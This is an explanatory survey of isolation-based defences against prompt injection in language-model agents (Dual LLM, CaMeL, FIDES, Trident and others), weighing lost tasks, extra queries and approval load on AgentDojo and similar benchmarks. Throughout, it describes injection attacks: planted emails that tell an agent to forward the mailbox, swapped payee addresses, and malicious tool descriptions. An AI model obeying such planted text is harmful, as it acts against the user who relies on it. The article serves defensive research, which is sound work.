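# What isolation costs language-model agents in lost tasks, extra computation and user approvals

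## How isolated agents work and where their costs arise

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a person's request by letting a large language model call tools, which are ordinary functions that read a mailbox, send a message or pay a bill. Strangers wrote much of what the agent reads, and some of them may be hostile. Prompt injection is text planted in that data to make the agent act against its user. Isolation-based designs use ordinary software to keep the model that chooses actions apart from untrusted or private data, so the protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack. With isolation, some tasks fail or become impossible, the agent usually needs more model calls, and the user may have to approve actions that an unprotected agent would carry out without asking.

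### The ordinary loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague, Ana. An ordinary agent does this in a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes formally. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns either a request to call a tool or a final reply to the user, which ends the loop. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This task takes three queries. The first returns the call that fetches the emails, the second returns the summary and the call that sends it to Ana, and the third returns a confirmation for the user.

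The assistant is vulnerable because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the three emails all reach the model as one string of text. If the second email tells the assistant to drop its task and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address, the model already has the tool to comply. It may well ignore the instruction, but nothing outside the model stops it from obeying. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this agent hijacking and also attributes it to merging trusted instructions and task data into a single input.

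### Building the isolated version

The software developer Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. The planner receives only trusted input, mainly the user's request, and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools at all, so it does limited damage if an injection takes it over. Between them sits a controller, which is conventional software. When the emails arrive, the controller stores them in a named variable and gives the planner only the name. The plan for Ana's summary then looks like this:

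```
emails  = read_emails(3)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_message(to="Ana", body=summary)
```

The planner can produce all three lines without reading any email. The injected sentence reaches the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. Willison allowed the planner to see the quarantined model's output in one case. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check the answer and pass it to the planner, since a category name cannot contain instructions.

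An email can therefore no longer choose the agent's actions, but it can still corrupt the data they use. Costa and colleagues point out that an email might instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the agent would then send. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a system called CaMeL and identified a more serious flaw in Willison's pattern, which he recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In his example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but an injection in the notes makes it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows a correct plan and sends the document to the wrong person. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap as one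 between control flow (which calls run, in what order and under what conditions) and data flow (the values that pass through those calls), and hiding data in variables secures only the control flow.

A label is a mark on a piece of data that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Software copies labels forward, so whatever the agent derives from labelled data inherits the strictest combination of the input labels. This spread is called taint. If the agent summarises three emails and one is untrusted, the whole summary is untrusted. Only people allowed to read all three emails may read the summary. For example, if the user, Ana and Bo may read the first email, only the user and Ana the second, and the user, Ana and Chen the third, then only the user and Ana may read the summary.

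A flow policy is a fixed rule that checks these labels just before a tool runs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give each tool a ceiling for the label on the decision to call it and a ceiling for the label on each argument. The call goes ahead only if every label is at or below its ceiling. They rely on two basic policies, which protect different things:

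- Integrity means that untrusted data must not steer actions. The policy allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it arose from trusted material.
- Confidentiality means that private data must not reach the wrong reader. The policy allows data out only if every recipient belongs to its set of permitted readers.

Ana's summary passes both. The planner decided to send it and chose the recipient from the user's request alone. The body is untrusted, but a designer can require a trusted recipient without checking the body's integrity. The same rule would have protected Bob's document. In an ordinary loop with labels but no variables, the emails enter the conversation and taint everything the model produces afterwards, including the decision to write to Ana, so the integrity policy would block the message.

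Now suppose the colleague is Bo, who did not receive the second email. The confidentiality check fails, and whether the call runs depends on how the designer combined the policies. Kolluri and colleagues let a sending tool run if either check passes, reasoning that a user who names Bo in a trusted request presumably means it. Costa and colleagues use the same rule for email but require both checks to pass for adding people to a calendar event. Confidentiality checks alone would not prevent hijacking, since an injection could still trigger any call that leaks nothing, but they do limit how much harm a hijacked agent can do.

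The guarantees have limits. An observer who can see which tools run may infer something about hidden data from the sequence, and the policies of Costa and colleagues do not prevent that. These designs also trust the user, the planner and the tools. Trusting the tools matters in practice because quarantining their outputs does not protect against malicious text in their descriptions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving identical malicious text from a tool's output to its description raised attack success against the model Gemini-3-Flash, in an ordinary agent, from 8.8% to 74.6%.

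Two systems from 2025 combine these parts, and most later work builds on them. In CaMeL, the planner writes its whole plan at once as a program in restricted Python. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks the sources and permitted readers of every value, and calls policy functions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these functions as returning allow or deny. FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the loop and plans one step at a time. It hides a tool result only when the result's label is stricter than the conversation's. The planner can open a variable, but doing so taints the conversation from then on.

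### Where the costs arise

Costs arise at four places in the Ana example.

**An isolated planner cannot see the data it acts on.** Suppose the newest email is from Ana, who writes that she is on leave and that Bo is covering for her. An ordinary agent might notice this and ask the user before sending the summary, but the isolated planner sends it to Ana anyway. This does little harm when the task is a plain summary, but it can cause failure on a data-dependent task, one whose correct sequence of actions nobody can know before reading some data ("do whatever Ana's email asks"). Not seeing the data also leads to ordinary mistakes. Costa and colleagues examined the failures of FIDES running on the 2024 model GPT-4o and found that the planner mixed up variable names and made unnecessary calls that tainted the conversation.

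**A policy can block a legitimate action.** Under a strict confidentiality policy, the agent cannot send the summary to Bo, even though no attacker is involved and the user wants him to have it. The policy check relies only on labels, which are deliberately pessimistic, so the summary inherits the second email's restrictions even if none of its facts came from that email. The labels may also be wrong from the start, because FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, and someone may since have shared it more widely. When FIDES blocks a call, it returns a message to the planner, so the run need not end and the planner can try another route if there is one.

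**Isolation can require extra model queries.** For Ana's summary, a step-by-step design such as FIDES needs five queries, four to the planner (fetch, summarise, send, confirm) and one to the quarantined model, while the ordinary loop used three. The gap widens when the agent must extract several items, because the published version of FIDES, which was not optimised for speed, puts one question at a time to the quarantined model. CaMeL could in principle manage with two queries, one to write the program and one to summarise, if the program runs at the first attempt. The extra expense could be partly offset, since the CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, suggests that a smaller and cheaper model could do the quarantined work, perhaps on the user's own machine. Running it there would also keep the emails from the company that hosts the planner.

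Instead of failing, a blocked call can prompt the user to allow or refuse the action. In Willison's account of CaMeL, the system sends a message to a known address without asking, but may ask before sending one to an unknown address. Designers can therefore, to some extent, reduce failed tasks by accepting more prompts, or reduce prompts by accepting more failed tasks. A completion rate means little without the approval load, the number of prompts needed to achieve it. Prompts also protect only users who read them. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click OK on everything, and the CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among its limitations.

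### AgentDojo and its two rates

Much of the evidence on these costs comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to test agents under prompt injection. It contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; a Slack messaging service; a travel agency; and a bank. For each task, a short program checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated world to determine whether the agent succeeded. *AgentDojo* does not use a language model as judge because a good injection might hijack the judge as well.

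Attacks work the same way. An injection task states an attacker's goal, such as emailing a security code to an outsider, and a second program checks whether it came about. Pairing every user task with every injection task in its setting gave 629 security cases in 2024. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026). Two rates carry most of the later comparisons:

- The task completion rate is the share of user tasks that the agent completes correctly, normally measured with no attack present.
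- The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

Some papers add completion under attack, the share of security cases in which the agent still does the user's job.

These numbers are coarse because a single task changes overall completion by about one percentage point, and by about six in the banking setting, which has only 16 tasks. A low attack success rate can also reflect a weak model, since Debenedetti and colleagues observe that weak models often fail at the attacker's task too. In the original results, which *CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints, under 1% of attacks on Command-R+ succeeded, but the model completed only 25% of the user tasks.

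The scoring programs are also sometimes wrong. Costa and colleagues inspected successes by hand and found attacks that were counted as successful although a policy had blocked the call. They also found an agent that got credit for guessing the right hotel without seeing its reviews. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a case where the injected text overwrites the bill the user wants paid, so no agent could complete the task under attack. These problems don't make the scores useless, but differences of a point or two between designs deserve little weight.

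The choice of tasks probably matters more. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that the average AgentDojo task takes only three steps, and the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks because their tasks seldom depend on what the agent reads while working. AgentDojo's banking and Slack settings do contain a good number of tasks that depend on it. Still, a benchmark of short, mostly predictable tasks will tend to understate the drawbacks of a blind planner.

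In the 2024 results, which used models that are now outdated, GPT-4o completed 69.0% of tasks and the standard attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models without any defence resisted that attack in all of 20 banking cases. Adding a strict list of approved payees therefore prevented no further attacks, and it cut completion from 100% to 80% by blocking a legitimate first payment to someone new. Progress is uneven, however, and Sakib and colleagues still measured 54.9% attack success against GPT-4.1. Resistance to one fixed, published attack text is also weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts, which is why Debenedetti and colleagues designed the benchmark to accept new attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded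 once a second model rewrote the injected text based on earlier attempts.

Newer models also change how many tasks are lost to isolation. With policy checks switched off, so that only hiding data could reduce performance, FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent when both ran on GPT-4o. On o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the gap was 6.3 points. Most of the loss on GPT-4o therefore arose because the model handled variables badly. Absolute completion rates are also hard to compare across papers. The ordinary GPT-4o agent completed 69% of tasks in the original study but averaged about 84% across the four settings in the tests by Costa and colleagues, so it is safer to compare designs that one team ran on the same model.

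## Tasks that require reading the data first

A better model can learn to handle variables, but no model can base a plan on information that the design hides from it. Both problems lower an isolated agent's completion rate, and we can't tell from the rate alone which one is responsible. To separate them, we need to know exactly which tasks an agent can plan without reading the data.

### What makes a task data-dependent

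Costa and colleagues define a task as a triple, t = (q, T, D), where q is the user's request, T is the list of tools, and D is the set of states the data might be in when the agent starts, such as all the mailboxes the user could plausibly have. For each state d in D, ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task, and this set can differ from one state to another. An action is a tool call or the final reply. Queries to the model can come anywhere in a sequence without affecting whether it solves the task.

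A task is data-independent if the answer keys for all possible states have at least one entry in common:

```
⋂ ⟦t⟧(d)  ≠  ∅      (over every d in D, ignoring model queries)
```

A task is data-dependent if no single list of calls works for every state of the data. Otherwise, the agent can write out all its calls before opening anything. A call that passes on a variable counts as the same call whatever the variable holds, so sending "the contents of variable 1" to Ana does not make a task data-dependent.

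Realizability concerns a particular planner. Let Loop\*(σ₀, d, q) stand for the actions that result when the planner starts from its initial state σ₀, on data d, with request q. The planner realizes the task under a given model if

```
Loop*(σ₀, d, q) ∈ ⟦t⟧(d)      for every d in D
```

The planner therefore has to succeed on every mailbox the user might have, and one success on one mailbox proves little. Costa and colleagues sometimes use a looser test of the design alone, asking only whether any model, however capable, would make the planner succeed. A planner that can pass variables around but can't open them or consult a quarantined model fails this test on every data-dependent task.

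Both definitions depend on what D and T contain. If every possible mailbox held a meeting request, an agent would not need to check for one. Adding a quarantined model to the tools makes more tasks data-independent, because "summarise variable 1" is the same call whatever the emails contain.

### Three requests about the same mailbox

Costa and colleagues work through three requests under the rule that a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs only, with emails counted as untrusted.

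The easiest request is to forward the three latest emails as a chat message. An ordinary agent manages it in two calls, but breaks the rule, because it generates the second call with the emails already in its conversation. A variable-passing planner makes the same two calls and stays within the rule:

```
emails = read_emails(3)
send_message(to=user, message=emails)
```

If the user wants a summary instead, the variable-passing planner cannot write one without reading the emails, and if it opens the variable to read them, its next call is no longer safe. A quarantined model solves this by reading the emails in the planner's place, as in Ana's case.

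The last request is to check the three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create the calendar event. Suppose one email proposes Friday at 3pm with Alice and Charlie. The ordinary agent reads the emails and calls `set_event` with those details, or stops if there is no request. The isolated planner can fetch the emails and use the quarantined model to check them for a request, but the result goes into a variable the planner can't read, so it has to create the event or stop without that information. The task is data-dependent because no fixed list of calls is right in both cases, and adding a quarantined model does not by itself solve the problem.

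Unlike a step-by-step planner, CaMeL's planner can work around this by writing a program that contains a condition. The interpreter creates the event only if the quarantined model answers yes, and the planner never needs the answer. This covers every case the planner foresaw, but untrusted data now determines whether the call runs, so the flow policy has to account for that influence. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the same problem with confidential data. If a program sends an email only when an account balance exceeds a threshold, CaMeL treats the sending as influenced by the secret balance and refuses it.

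### Letting through a yes or no

FIDES solves the meeting task by letting the planner see a very small answer. Willison had already made an exception for answers drawn from fixed categories, and Costa and colleagues turn it into a sequence of calls:

```
emails  = read_emails(3)
answer  = quarantined_model("Is there a meeting request?", emails, output=yes/no)
inspect(answer)
details = quarantined_model("Extract the event details", emails)
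set_event(details)
```

Software restricts the quarantined model's output to the permitted values, so even a hijacked model can return only yes or no. The planner reads that answer but not the details. For a broader request, the planner could provide a list of options, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

When a question has n possible answers, whoever wrote the email can only choose among them. That gives them at most log₂(n) bits of influence, which is one bit for a yes-or-no question, two for a menu of four and about 3.3 for a menu of ten. After m such questions, the planner has received one of at most nᵐ sequences of answers, or m × log₂(n) bits. Ten yes-or-no questions therefore let an attacker choose among at most 1,024 courses of events, all made up of steps that the planner itself worked out.

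FIDES labels each answer with its type, ranking yes-or-no answers below choices from a fixed list, and those below free text. A flow policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted paragraph. Garby and colleagues object that this is hard to audit, because someone reviewing a run cannot tell whether an accepted value was harmless or an attack that fit the permitted type. They also point out that FIDES's own evaluation left the feature off. The completion rates from that evaluation therefore do not test the feature, which Costa and colleagues, who ran it, considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

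*Trident* (November 2026) counts the bits that untrusted data reveals. An administrator sets an influence budget β for what the planner learns from that data and a feedback budget σ for hidden successes and failures. A yes-or-no check uses one bit of β, and picking one of n candidates uses log₂(n + 1) bits, because "none of them" is also an answer. Reporting whether a call succeeded uses one bit of σ if the result depends on hidden data. *Trident* gives a machine-checked proof that an attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) observable runs when the trusted inputs, random choices and user's decisions are held fixed. Email addresses and web links stay hidden from the planner because no short list contains them.

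The accounting has to include the shape of the data, such as the length of a list, as well as its content. In a worked example from Costa and colleagues, the agent had to add Alice to the chat channel with the fewest messages. Every channel name and message was hidden, but the planner still managed this by counting the variables returned for each channel. Anyone who can post messages can change that count. *Trident* either includes list lengths in its accounting or hides them.

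The numerical bound is loose. On *Trident*'s own benchmark the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence, and 19 bits are enough to distinguish more than 500,000 possibilities. The budgets were set too high to stop anything in the main experiments, so the good security results there came from sealing the text, from the policies and from user review. Sealing worked as intended. An undefended planner typically received 376 to 400 of the 428 characters of an injection, while no *Trident* planner received a fragment longer than 46 characters. Every fragment of 24 characters or more also appeared in attack-free runs or in the planner's own proposals.

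*Trident* acknowledges that even a single bit can do damage if the policy allows both outcomes. In the meeting task, a stranger who writes a plausible request gets an event into the calendar and chooses its time and guest list. The constrained answer only prevents the same email from also making the agent forward the mailbox.

### Requests to follow whatever a document asks

Constrained answers help less when the request leaves more open. *Trident* grades requests by how much they leave to outside content. Telling Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late leaves nothing to it. Asking for help with the pending tasks in Jane's email about a weekend buffet leaves the actions open but fixes the sender and subject, which a policy can use to limit what the agent does. "Do what Jane's email says" fixes only where to look, and no policy can reliably separate what the user wanted from what an attacker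 added, because both arrive as instructions in the same email. A menu does not help much here, because a short one will leave out things Jane might legitimately ask for, and one long enough to include them gives the attacker the same options.

One task in AgentDojo's banking setting requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task with policy checks off, the planner, which could not read the file, wrote a program with a branch for each tool. The program then carried out whatever instructions the file contained, including the attacker's, and two attacks succeeded.

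Their own agent, Randori, lets the planner write endorsements into its program before any outside data arrives. An endorsement is an instruction to treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. Removing this ability lowered task completion in the banking setting from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. The setting has only 16 tasks and the margins of error are around 20 points, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. Garby and colleagues name three tasks that Randori cannot do without endorsement, all of which act on the contents of a file. Not all of them are data-dependent in the formal sense. Paying a bill, for example, takes the same two calls whatever the bill contains, but a policy against untrusted payees blocks the payment.

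Endorsement allowed attacks on Randori to succeed in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both with the same pairing of task and attack. The user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A system can block this attack only by refusing the legitimate request too or by judging whether the file's contents look suspicious, and isolation was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

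Most requests fall somewhere between these extremes, and no theory yet covers them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same meeting example and calls the question of which such tasks can be secured the deepest open problem in the area. The usual solution is to ask the user. *Trident* grades the cases in order but still relies on the user's approval for the hardest ones.

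### How many AgentDojo tasks are data-dependent

Costa and colleagues classified all 97 AgentDojo tasks by hand and split the data-independent ones by whether a quarantined model has to read something during the task. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Setting | Passing variables is enough | Also needs a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (40 tasks) | 19 (47.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 2 (5%) |
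| Travel (20) | 0 | 18 (90%) | 2 (10%) |
| Banking (16) | 3 (18.7%) | 6 (37.5%) | 7 (43.8%) |
| Slack (21) | 4 (19.0%) | 8 (38.1%) | 9 (42.9%) |
| All (97) | 26 (27%) | 51 (53%) | 20 (21%) |

A planner that never reads untrusted data could thus complete about four in five tasks, provided it has a quarantined model to read the data for it. The share it could not complete differs greatly between office work and banking, which an average over the whole benchmark hides.

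*AgentDyn* gives a much lower count, with only 6 of the 97 tasks requiring dynamic planning. The two counts probably measure different things. Under the formal definition, one unknown condition makes a task data-dependent, whereas *AgentDyn* seems to count only tasks in which new steps become necessary along the way. Neither count estimates how often real users make such requests, because the benchmark's designers chose the tasks and needed ones that a short program could grade.

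### Completion with policy checks switched off

Costa and colleagues measured the effect of hiding data alone by running three planners without a flow policy or attacks. The ordinary planner has access to all the data. The variable-passing planner cannot open variables or consult a quarantined model, and is instructed to halt if it needs to inspect data. FIDES can open variables and consult a quarantined model. The table shows completion rates in percent, next to the share of tasks that a purely variable-passing planner could solve by design.

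| Setting | Solvable by passing variables | GPT-4o: ordinary | GPT-4o: variable-passing | GPT-4o: FIDES | o1: ordinary | o1: variable-passing | o1: FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5 | 75.0 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 70.0 | 24.5 | 77.5 |
| Travel | 0 | 70.0 | 43.0 | 50.0 | 82.0 | 2.0 | 75.0 |
| Banking | 18.7 | 98.8 | 57.4 | 65.0 | 96.2 | 28.8 | 78.8 |
| Slack | 19.0 | 93.3 | 38.1 | 63.8 | 87.6 | 17.2 | 79.0 |
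| Mean of the four | 21.3 | 84.3 | 46.5 | 60.6 | 84.0 | 18.1 | 77.6 |

The variable-passing results with GPT-4o are higher than they should be. The planner got credit for 43% of the travel tasks, although none of them can be solved without reading some data. Costa and colleagues examined such cases and found three causes.

- The scoring program sometimes checks too little.
- The planner sometimes guesses. One banking task asks what a New Year's gift cost, which ought to require reading the descriptions of the transactions. Only one transaction fell on January 1, so the planner reported that amount and was right.
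- In some tasks the correct outcome is to do nothing. One request is to pay a bill "like last month" when the details are missing, and a planner that halts because it cannot see anything passes.

A planner realizes a task only if it succeeds for every state in D, but AgentDojo tests only one state, so it cannot expose such guesses. If the account had contained a second payment on January 1, the guess about the gift could easily have been wrong. A blind planner's score on a fixed benchmark therefore partly measures how easy the data are to guess.

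With o1, the variable-passing planner averaged 18.1%, close to the 21.3% that the design allows. The paper describes o1 as doing well in this mode, but its own table does not support that. o1 is the better model, but it probably scored lower than GPT-4o because it sensibly followed the instruction to halt where GPT-4o guessed. The match with theory is only rough, since o1 also failed about half of the workspace tasks that it could have done.

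FIDES is a clearer test of the model's own mistakes, because with policy checks off it can open any variable and the design rules out no tasks. The gap already described, which shrank from 23.7 points with GPT-4o to 6.3 with o1, therefore comes entirely from such mistakes. In the workspace setting, FIDES with o1 came out ahead. GPT-4o often used the quarantined model correctly, but not consistently. In one Slack task it fetched the list of channels even though the user had already named the channel, which let untrusted data into the conversation.

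This freedom to open variables also makes FIDES insecure without a policy. After Costa and colleagues removed the cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, the attack used in these tests had succeeded 152 times against the ordinary planner, 21 times against FIDES and never against the variable-passing planner.

More recent tests suggest that fumbling has largely gone away. Kolluri and colleagues ran FIDES with every blocked call approved, which is close to having no policy. On GPT-4o it completed 56.3% of AgentDojo tasks, against 72.2% for the ordinary agent. On the reasoning model o4-mini it completed 75.7% against 70.1%, and on GPT-5 78.9% against 72.3%. With standard deviations of about three points, the lead is uncertain, but the earlier deficit is gone. This helps with the four-fifths of AgentDojo tasks that a planner can solve without reading untrusted data. The remaining tasks still can't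 be solved unless the planner reads the data or the data is allowed some influence over it.

Garby and colleagues report results for newer models in the banking setting, where data-dependent tasks are common. CaMeL without policy checks completed 66.7% of runs on GPT-5.2 and 70.8% on MiMo-v2.5. Both rates are above the 56% of banking tasks that are data-independent, as expected if conditions in the program handle some data-dependent tasks and a few others need no action. However, the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points, and the results include no undefended agent for comparison.

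### Benchmarks made of data-dependent tasks

If isolated planners fail on data-dependent tasks, *AgentDyn* should be close to a worst case, because all 60 of its tasks are of this kind. They cover shopping, software projects and daily life, and average about seven steps. Each requires the agent to follow at least one legitimate instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the 60 on any of four models. Undefended agents completed 53.3% with GPT-4o, 51.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10% with Llama 3.3 70B. CaMeL's result is expected from the choice of tasks, since a program written in advance was unlikely to fit any of them.

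*Trident* includes a benchmark, ReplanInject, whose 45 tasks are more finely graded by how much depends on the content the agent reads. In two tasks, the request fully specifies what to do. In 22, the request specifies the action, and the content determines a condition or a choice, such as whether a venue is confirmed. In 18, the content determines which actions to take and how many. In the last three, the request specifies only where to look. On GPT-4.1, with no attack present, CaMeL completed 7.4% of the tasks and FIDES 4.4%, while an undefended agent completed about 86%.

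These runs had policy checks switched on, so policy denials add to the other causes of failure. CaMeL succeeded in 116 of its 1,215 runs on GPT-4.1, including runs under attack. In 574 runs, nearly half, the program proposed a call that carried nothing from an attacker, but the policy denied it because it depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

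Constrained answers recover a good part of this loss. *Trident* completed 56.7% to 74.2% of the 40 partly open tasks, depending on the model, when there was no attack and every request for approval was granted. On the 18 tasks where the content determines the actions, it completed 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs. In a reading of 48 failed runs, 27 failed because the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and 18 because the quarantined model answered wrongly or the planner stopped too early. Only one failed because the planner needed text that the design keeps sealed.

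That count probably understates the effect of preventing the planner from reading the data. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, a version of FIDES that may read the content and then ask the user to approve its calls completed 75.2% of attacked runs, against 64.4% for *Trident*. Its lead came entirely from the 18 tasks where the content determines the actions, and the two designs did equally well on the other 27. A planner that works from a handful of yes-or-no answers can in principle reach the right plan, but it seems to make more mistakes than one that has read the email. Tasks that are impossible for such a planner are therefore harder to separate in practice from tasks it does badly than the definitions suggest. However, FIDES's planner had taken in text derived from untrusted data in 90% of its runs on that model, and after that only the user could stop an injection from succeeding.

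### Withholding personal data

Isolation can also protect private data from the party the agent is talking to. An agent that fills in a form or books an appointment has access to a profile of its user, and the other party may try to talk it into revealing more than the task requires. *AirGapAgent* (2024) first uses a language model as a filter to select the personal data the task needs. The agent that talks to the outsider receives only that data, so it cannot leak the rest.

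If the filter withholds a field that turns out to be necessary, the agent cannot finish the task. This resembles data dependence, because the filter must select fields before the conversation starts, and the clinic may ask about an allergy that nothing in the user's request suggested would matter.

On synthetic profiles and tasks, *AirGapAgent* scored about 90% on both utility and privacy and withstood attacks that cut an ordinary agent's privacy by about 50%. These results come from 2024 models, and later models may well filter better. A utility score of 90% could also mean that more than 10% of errands fail. If the score applied to each field separately and errors were independent, a form that needs five fields would be complete only 59% of the time.

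A language model decides what this filter hides, whereas ordinary software decides in FIDES and CaMeL. *AirGapAgent* leaves open whether a model can give any meaningful guarantee. Labels could in principle do the hiding instead, but the FIDES experiments did not test this. Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data and left private data visible to the planner, so their completion rates do not include any tasks lost by hiding it. *Trident* likewise protects only against outside influence. When its agent accepts an invitation, the sender learns of a gap in the user's calendar. The paper suggests metering such disclosures in bits as well, with a budget for each recipient, but leaves this to future work.

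## Legitimate tasks that flow policies block

A planner can have all the information it needs and write a correct plan, yet still fail because a flow policy blocks one of its calls. This can happen without an attacker because the check compares labels, which don't record what the user wants.

### A bill the agent may read but not pay

Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay the bill in a file. The agent is an ordinary loop with labels added. It labels her request trusted and files untrusted, because other people can write files. In Costa and colleagues' scheme, each new call inherits the label of the whole conversation.

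| Step | Conversation label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to pay the bill | Trusted | |
| The planner calls `read_file` | Trusted | The call runs |
| The bill's text enters the conversation | Untrusted | |
| The planner calls `send_money` | Untrusted | The check fails, because a payment needs a trusted decision |

The outcome is the same even if the bill is genuine and the planner copied the account number correctly. Retrying in the same conversation doesn't help, because further messages can only make the label stricter.

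FIDES can avoid this refusal. Its planner keeps the bill in a variable, has the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount, and passes both to `send_money` without reading them. In the experiments of Costa and colleagues, the payment goes through because the payment rule checks only the decision to pay and ignores the labels on the arguments. The same rule would also allow payment of a forged bill, because the account number comes from the file. Preventing that requires checking the payee's label too, which would also block the genuine bill, however the planner handles variables.

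Confidentiality rules can also block a payment. In Randori, the agent built by Garby and colleagues, the recipient of a payment must be permitted to read its amount, subject and date. Suppose the user asks the agent to send her sister the same sum she paid the dentist last month, and the record of that payment lists only the user and the dentist as readers. The sister is not a permitted reader, so the agent can't copy the amount into the new payment. If the user had typed the figure herself, the check would have passed. A rule that lets a trusted request override the confidentiality check, like the one FIDES uses for email, would also allow the payment.

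### Over-tainting

Over-tainting happens when a label spreads to data or decisions that the labelled material did not influence. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise the bill and then pay her rent, and gives the landlord's account number in the request. The rent payment does not depend on the bill, but in an ordinary agent loop with labels it fails if the agent has already read the bill, whereas both steps succeed if the agent pays first.

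Flow policies block legitimate tasks because software cannot determine which parts of a model's input shaped its output, so it treats the output as if all of them did. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method that looks for the messages that affected a response and regenerates the response from those alone. It comes from an earlier paper that six of them co-wrote, and they left it out of FIDES for simplicity.

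The number of legitimate tasks a flow policy blocks also depends on how data is labelled at the start. For their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targets it. If one attack uses the body of an email, every email body is untrusted, including those from the user's manager. A company could instead trust authenticated mail from its staff. It would see fewer refusals, but it would also trust any staff account that an attacker takes over. The completion rates below reflect the fairly strict labelling used in the tests.

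Trackers also sometimes treat untrusted text as trusted. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter does this once a program inserts the text into a longer string. Such errors allow calls that the policy should block, so the measured completion rate can be slightly higher than it would be under correct enforcement.

### FIDES with policy checks

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without attacks. The last column gives the percentage of tasks that a planner can lay out without reading untrusted data. This is a rough upper limit on FIDES's completion rate, because the payment rule and similar rules do not check the labels on arguments.

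| Setting | GPT-4o: ordinary, no checks | GPT-4o: ordinary, checks | GPT-4o: FIDES, checks | o1: ordinary, checks | o1: FIDES, checks | Data-independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 | 95.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
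| Mean of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 | 74.6 |

On GPT-4o, an older model, the checks halved the ordinary planner's completion rate. FIDES with checks had a completion rate 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary planner with checks, and 34 points lower than the ordinary planner without them. People disagree about whether an ordinary planner with checks is a fair baseline. The checks stopped every attack that the policies forbid, for all the planners tested.

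Travel tasks are an exception. The ordinary planner lost none of them to the policies, because many use tools that the policies allow in an untrusted conversation as long as no private data leaks. FIDES did worse than the ordinary planner on travel tasks because GPT-4o handled the variables badly, and most of that gap closed with o1.

Switching on FIDES's checks lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.6 points and o1's by 16.8. The better model, o1, probably lost more because GPT-4o often failed for other reasons before it reached a check, while o1 got far enough for the policy to refuse it.

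The ceiling helps show which losses a better model could recover. FIDES with o1 was already at the ceiling in banking and within three points of it in Slack. Further progress in either setting needs different policies or a safe way to let the planner learn something from the data. In the workspace setting, it was 30 points short. The checks lowered its score there by 13 points even though only 5% of the tasks are data-dependent, so the planner was presumably tainting the conversation by opening data it didn't need to open. A more careful model should avoid much of that loss.

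Costa and colleagues reviewed the failures with GPT-4o and judged that most were intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as to schedule a payment or update the user's details, and the policies exist to prevent this. An agent that reaches the ceiling may also have completed tasks that the policy should have blocked. One such task is to change the password if a suspicious transaction turns up. The transaction's description was hidden, but its amount and date counted as trusted, and the planner guessed from the large amount that the transaction was suspicious. It changed the password without opening the description, so the conversation stayed trusted, the policy allowed the call, and the task counted as completed.

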